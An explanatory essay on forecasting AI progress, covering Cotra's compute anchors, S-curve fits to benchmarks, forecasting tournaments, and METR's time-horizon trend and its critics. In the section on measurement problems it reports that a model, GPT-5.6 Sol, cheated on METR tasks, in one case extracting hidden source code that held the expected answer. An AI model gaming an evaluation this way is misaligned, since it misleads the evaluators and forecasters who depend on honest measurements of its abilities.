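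Several of her judgement calls made an early date less likely, though she gave a reason for each. She raised the lifetime anchor 10,000-fold, reserved 10% for the chance that every anchor was too low, slowed the efficiency gains and capped them. The result also matched the views around her. A reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* agrees that "~30 year median timelines" fairly summarised what Open Philanthropy believed in about 2020.

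There is also evidence against the suspicion. Cotra's spending forecast was bold for its time. Another commenter dismissed it in 2020 as a non-expert's mistake about how much investors would lend, but later admitted being wrong. The foundation also published reports that reached different answers. One, based only on general assumptions about how often ambitious research succeeds, gave a probability of about 20% by 2100, while Davidson's gave earlier dates than Cotra's. Alexander looked into the suspicion and became less convinced of it, because Cotra had so little research on algorithms to choose from and most of her other inputs were about right.

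Nobody can test what Cotra would have done with a different efficiency rate, but her spreadsheet could produce other dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls replacing each value with his own at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took the model's ability to give 2030 or 2050 equally well as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had instead changed his intuitions.

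## Benchmark scores

To get a date from compute, Cotra had to guess how much a transformative model would need. A forecaster who extends the trend in benchmark scores can skip that step, because a score measures what a model can already do on one set of tasks. But scores have a ceiling, and the best models often get close to it within a few years of a benchmark's release.

### Fitting an S-curve

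Suppose the best model answers 20% of a benchmark's questions correctly in 2023 and 50% in 2024. A straight line through these scores gives 80% in 2025 and an impossible 110% in 2026. Forecasters therefore often fit a logistic curve, the simplest S-shape:

$$s(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *s* is the score at time *t*, *M* the ceiling and *k* the steepness. The midpoint *t*₀ is when the score reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. If the ceiling is 100%, the formula rearranges to

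$$\ln\frac{s}{1 - s} = k(t - t_0)$$

The fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) is the odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one. On this curve the odds multiply by the same factor every year, so a forecaster can fit a straight line to their logarithm. In the example, the odds quadruple from 1:4 to 1:1. Quadrupling again gives 4:1, or 80%, in 2025, the same as a straight line through the scores themselves. Quadrupling once more gives 16:1, or 94%, in 2026.

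The midpoint of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early scores. If the best model solves one of a benchmark's 100 questions this year and two next year, the S-curve through those scores reaches 50% about five and a half years after the second test. If the model happens to solve three in the second year, the wait is about three years. If it solves only one again, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. Luck matters much less near the middle. With scores of 40% and then 60%, one extra right answer on the second test moves the date of reaching 90% by about two months.

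An unknown ceiling makes this worse because the slowing it causes may not be visible in early scores, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that forecasts from S-curves tend to be poor unless the data run past the midpoint. The rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, based on about 35,000 simulated fits, also assumes data for at least half of the curve.

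Benchmarks have a known ceiling of 100%, less a few points for faulty questions, which is an advantage in forecasting. But once the best score has passed 50%, there is not much left to forecast.

### Predicting scores from compute

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to predict how larger successors of GPT-3 would score on benchmarks. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on 11 kinds of task, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero, then plotted them against how well each version predicted text. He used published formulas relating text prediction to compute to estimate the score for each size of training run. This method doesn't require guessing how fast scores rise each year, but a forecaster who wants a date also has to predict how fast compute will grow.

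He had almost no data past the midpoint, so he drew both straight lines and S-curves. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times more compute, costing about $1 billion, and more probably 100,000 to a million times more, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thought better algorithms and cheaper chips would reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

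Finnveden first checked the trend in April 2022 against Google's PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. He reported in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* that its average score was on the trend. He didn't consider this strong evidence, because the average counted very different tests equally. Two years of better algorithms should also have lifted PaLM above the trend, so the result was arguably slightly disappointing.

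Average scores hid a lot of variation between tasks. The smaller versions of GPT-3 made no progress on arithmetic or unscrambling words, and then the larger ones improved very quickly. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times more compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. For single tasks they were off by about 18 points, which is still better than chance. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, which is one argument for combining benchmarks into a single score.

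### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes on each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

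| Date | Median forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | – | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The last figure is from January 2025, when a question that Barnett (2021) had posted on the forecasting site Metaculus closed.

The forecasts effectively followed an S-curve on which the odds of a right answer roughly doubled each year. The odds actually rose about 14-fold in the first ten months, and the best score in June 2022 was close to the forecast for June 2025. An S-curve was a sensible shape, but the forecasters had little basis for its slope because developers had tried too few models on MATH by then to establish a trend.

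Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the first forecasts came due. Had Google published it a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A record can stay flat for a year and then rise by 40 points in a day, so a comparison on a single date can be very misleading. The 2023 scores are less ambiguous.

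Steinhardt reviewed the first year in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%, again far out in the tail of their predictions. They were somewhat too pessimistic about recognising actions in video, and somewhat too optimistic about recognising images altered to fool the model. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. It doesn't explain the miss on MATH, because Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

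One commenter on the review suggested that forecasters in 2021 might have done better by looking at how fast models had improved on other benchmarks after release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That one case is a good reason for a much wider range in the MATH forecast, though it doesn't justify a median of 50%.

Steinhardt made forecasts in July 2022 and scored them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH and MMLU results both fell well within his range. For MATH, he had looked at past progress and listed improvements that developers were likely to make, estimating how many points each would add. Most of those improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more text. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too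 low.

The rules about which results count can affect a record score almost as much as a year's progress. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. The contest excluded the result because the human test-takers had not been allowed calculators, so the official record remained 69.6%.

### Larger tournaments and the 2025 survey

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic indicators, though that could be chance.

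This looks like the opposite of Cotra's error, since she expected training compute to grow more slowly than it did. But the tournament's questions were about other quantities, such as the speed of the best graphics processors per dollar and the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Many of those supercomputers run physical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may also depend mostly on conference deadlines. The finding about benchmarks is therefore more useful than the one about compute. Accuracy was poor throughout, only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

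Another tournament, in 2022, had 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records on other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
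| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts were less surprised. Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together, so these four misses count as fewer than four independent mistakes.

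A survey about 2025 had much better results. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
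|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and said only that the tasks seemed hard. Others expected companies to hide high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks might also be good at attacking real systems.

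The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors partly cancelled. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, but o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which the survey used to settle the question.

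Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters who gave them had a reasonable sense of how wrong they might be.

Experts surveyed a year later did worse. In November and December 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. But GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

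### Todd's scoring in October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Progress they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

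Todd made the same mistake as the experts. In March 2025 he described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now thinks about three of those descriptions are on track and three or four were too slow. On the same expert panel in August 2025, he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

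He gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Second, he added percentage points where he should have multiplied. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step on an S-curve as one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like a step from 10% to 12%.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and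 finding something new.

Todd's ranking comes from a period when AI progress sped up, which will make the most aggressive forecasters look best whatever their method. Some people were still too optimistic. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of that year and thought 75% wasn't unreasonable.

### Trend lines against judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 forecasts with a rule that simply extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat the rule. The group's median forecast was far more accurate than a typical member's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. The comparison covered all 38 questions with known answers, including those on nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Many concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which favour a simple rule, so the result doesn't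 show that a trend line would have beaten the experts on AI benchmarks.

A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend still has to choose which scores to start from. On FrontierMath, for example, a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have drawn an S-curve through two scores, the latest one of 40.7% and one from about a year earlier.

| Earlier score | Forecast for September 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
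|---|---|---|
| 2%, just before o3 | 89% | October 2026 |
| 24%, just after o3 | 55% | Spring 2029 |

The earlier scores are only weeks apart, yet the predicted date moves by about two and a half years. The actual score of 94% in September 2026 fits the first curve better, but a forecaster could not have known that in advance and might reasonably have treated o3 as a one-off jump and preferred the second. Using every score in between would have made the slope less sensitive to o3, but a benchmark only a year old has few such scores.

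Extending a trend seems to predict scores better than relying on a vague sense that the tasks are hard, as on Cybench. It didn't clearly do better than starting from the trend and then considering what developers were about to change, as Steinhardt did in 2022. A new benchmark may have no trend to extend, in which case forecasters have to rely on judgement or the history of other benchmarks.

### From a score to useful work

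Benchmark scores can rise quickly. When FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, was new in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The odds of a right answer rose nearly 800-fold, from 1:19 to about 41:1.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary work, real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It counted how often an agent's result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The best agent therefore still fell short on most of these projects a few weeks after AI had nearly exhausted some of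 the hardest mathematics problems written for it.

The forecast for the index also depends heavily on the choice of curve. An exponential through 2.5% and 41.3% reaches 90% in about February 2027 and passes 100% within weeks. An S-curve reaches 90% in about September 2027, and a straight line does so in early 2028. In Anthropic's table, the next-best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score only about 21%. Without Fable 5.2, the S-curve would have reached 90% in mid-2028, so a single release made the predicted date earlier by most of a year.

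Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to mark. RE-Bench, for example, uses tidy research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Finnveden noted in 2020 that researchers often build a benchmark by keeping the questions that current models get wrong, so its difficulty partly reflects the weaknesses of one generation of models. He thought a model with near-perfect scores on GPT-3's benchmarks would be able to automate some routine work, such as customer service, but probably not most jobs.

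Usefulness does not always lag behind scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have raised that to only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, a smaller share than on any of the benchmarks.

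Other measures of AI's effects changed much less. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

Much of the disagreement about when AI will transform the economy is about how benchmark scores translate into economic effects. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. They disagree in large part about how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards AGI, so they could agree on next year's scores and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level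 machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

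## The length of tasks AI can complete

Benchmark scores have a ceiling and an unclear relation to real work. METR tried to avoid both problems by measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tasks can always be longer, so the scale has no fixed maximum, and forecasters can choose a threshold that is meaningful outside the test, such as a month of work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also gave as a reason for using length that AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

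Forecasts of automated AI research that draw on the length of tasks AI can complete include the *AI 2027* scenario and the revised forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

### How METR gets a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark the result of each one. The original suite had 170 tasks, according to *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critical essay in the online publication Transformer. They included 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds and seven machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. The other 97 ranged from about a minute to 30 hours.

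METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks in the later suite, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

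Next, METR gives the model tools and lets it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Finally, METR fits a curve of success against human time:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*. The constant α is higher for a more capable model, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

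For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On the success curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, so GPT-5 should complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

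A model with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a person who already knows the code. METR also requires that a task can't be trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

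### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues originally fit a trend to models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months. By August 2025, the estimate depended on the period used. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

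In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For data since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For data since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that fit still used the old measurements for the earliest models.

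The two fits used mostly the same models. The line became steeper because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

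Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which would take about five more doublings to reach. The next table starts from five hours in November 2025 and applies each of the measured rates.

| Data and tasks | Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 35 | Late 2028 |
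| Since 2023, original tasks | 5.4 months | 27 | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 4.3 months | 22 | September 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 18 | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 2.9 months | 15 | February 2027 |

The revised tasks alone bring the date forward by more than five months when the fit starts in 2023. Starting the fit in 2024 brings it forward by another seven months.

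GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, ten months after Opus 4.5. By then the horizon should have been about 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, 25 if every 4.3 months, 34 if every 3.6 months and 55 if every 2.9 months. A horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, fits the faster rates much better, even allowing for the change of tasks. Starting from 40 hours also makes the choice of rate less important, because reaching 167 hours takes just over two more doublings, which is seven months at the fastest pace METR now reports and 14 at the old one.

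### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR since writing the Biological Anchors report, forecast the time horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but she went a little higher because she couldn't tell whether the faster recent pace was real.

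Going from five to 24 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of just under six months. The 131-day rate would have given about 42 hours, just outside her range. Todd made a similar compromise between an old trend and a new one in his benchmark forecasts, which were also too low.

She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the dataset's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take one person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found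 it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 hours in early February requires a doubling time of about three and a half months, so she had moved to the fast trend. The January forecast was too low, since GPT-6 Astra reached the top of her range with about three months left in the forecast period. The March guess may turn out too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December.

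Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If every long project were a collection of 80-hour tasks, an AI that could do those consistently could make progress on projects of any size. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled steadily every 3.6 months, AI would take about 13 months to go from tasks of one working month to tasks of one working year. In Cotra's extreme case, it would reach both at almost the same time.

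She thought the extreme case probably wouldn't hold, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could complete without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person.

### The exponential fit and the 16-hour limit

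METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, so it could not estimate a ceiling from the data.

That is a good defence of the exponential up to March 2025, but a single exponential should have the same doubling time in every window, and METR's doubling times get shorter as the window starts later. Either the pace changed once, around 2024, or growth is still accelerating. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits a single change better. If growth were still accelerating, the doubling time in late 2026 should be well below the 89 days that METR found for data since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

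The companies' move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suspects sped up gains on Epoch AI's capability index, could also explain a single speed-up in the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, progress may slow again once companies have exploited the method, and work that is harder to check may never have sped up.

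As models improved, the old suite ran out of tasks they could not do. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that it needed much longer tasks, because most of those behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few tasks were that long, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the uncertainty about that one model corresponds to 13 months in a predicted date.

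Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it treated them. A forecaster could therefore get a different trend from the same model and tasks by changing how cheating is scored.

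### Is ten times longer always ten times harder?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and let the relation between difficulty and human time bend to fit the data.

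The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for an AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but it needed a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

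Nguyen and Fithian also checked their curves on tasks left out of the fit. Their predictions beat those of their baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human time, and when they rescaled those scores to match METR's chart, the two series almost coincided. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. The match also makes it unlikely that the flat stretch produced the faster growth since 2023.

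It does make it harder to predict when AI will reach the next threshold. The old tasks stopped at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. If a 167-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a 40-hour one, AI will reach the month-long horizon almost as soon as it reaches the 40-hour one. If difficulty rises faster with length beyond that point, the month-long horizon will arrive later than any rate in the table implies. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can read the pace of improvement directly from a chart.

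### Whose hours are they?

Witkin argues that the data on how long humans take is too poor to support any conclusion. Each task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people found through METR's professional network. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so most of them earned more by working slowly. METR also timed its own engineers on problems from its own code, and they were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside contractors.

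METR says its times describe people with little background in the project, so part of this gap comes from a difference in definition. If all the times were 5 to 18 times too long for the purpose, a date predicted using a doubling time of 3.6 months would move by 8 to 15 months. That is a large error, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Witkin replies that the errors differ between short and long tasks. Specialists can't save much time on a four-minute task, but they might finish a five-hour one in an hour. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes 32 months later, so the horizon doubled every five months. If specialists needed only a fifth of the time for the longest tasks, the doubling time would be 7.7 months instead.

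But some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that growth was faster than measured. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A fixed delay like this inflates short times proportionally more than long ones. If GPT-4's horizon were half as long, the doubling time would be 4.3 months instead of five. Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the middle group of tasks carried some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training. Such exposure would exaggerate growth only if newer models benefited more than older ones.

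In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to measure how much the human task times matter. METR's intervals treat those times as exact, while the reanalysis allowed for small samples, failed attempts and tasks nobody had completed.

| What the reanalysis changed or measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the human times included | Intervals around horizons 14% wider |
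| Failed human attempts counted | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| All times wrong by the typical spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Doubling time, in every variation | Changes by less than 10% |

An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. A 10% error in the doubling time moves an 18-month forecast by less than two months. These results suggest that random errors, and errors that affect all tasks alike, change the forecasts little, but they don't settle Witkin's argument about specialists. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger people had, the long tasks would look too short and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated, which is the opposite of the bias that Witkin suspects.

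### Work that a program can't mark

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little relation between the two when it tried the method on video understanding.

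Ordinary computer use falls in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared five models with timed human users. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76% were hard for the models. But so were 44% of those that took people under half an hour, mainly because the models had trouble understanding what was on the screen and interacting with it. A forecaster who extended METR's software trend to this work would expect those short tasks to be nearly solved.

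The original METR paper had already scored its tasks for "messiness", the features of real work that most test tasks lack, such as scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. No model of early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The November 2026 update also tested judgement. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

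Ratings like these don't form a trend that can be extrapolated, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar experience at Epoch AI, where none of the six leading models tested on the staff's own tasks met the standard expected of an employee.

### OpenAI's and Google's own tasks

By late 2026, OpenAI and Google had published data on how well AI did the work that their own employees gave it. The writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with METR's trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and concluded that the trend was badly misleading. He estimated that the best models on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

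Part of that gap comes from comparing each company with the best model anywhere. When Naam used each company's own models instead, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He reports three objections to the comparison.

One possible problem is that Naam used the wrong measure. METR had not measured these time horizons directly, so he converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into hours. The conversion extends a relation based on METR's old tasks into a range where METR considered those tasks unreliable, so his estimates could easily be several times too high or too low.

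Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. That could explain the difference between 133 and 33, but not the 33 that remains after matching the models. Anthropic has released no comparable data, and it redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, but an employee may ask an agent to run an experiment that can't work or fix a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five. The 50% horizon falls by a smaller proportion, from 137 minutes to 88. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80%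 horizon.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon was therefore probably over two hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only about five and a half times the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could explain the wider gap, but so could uneven ability. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

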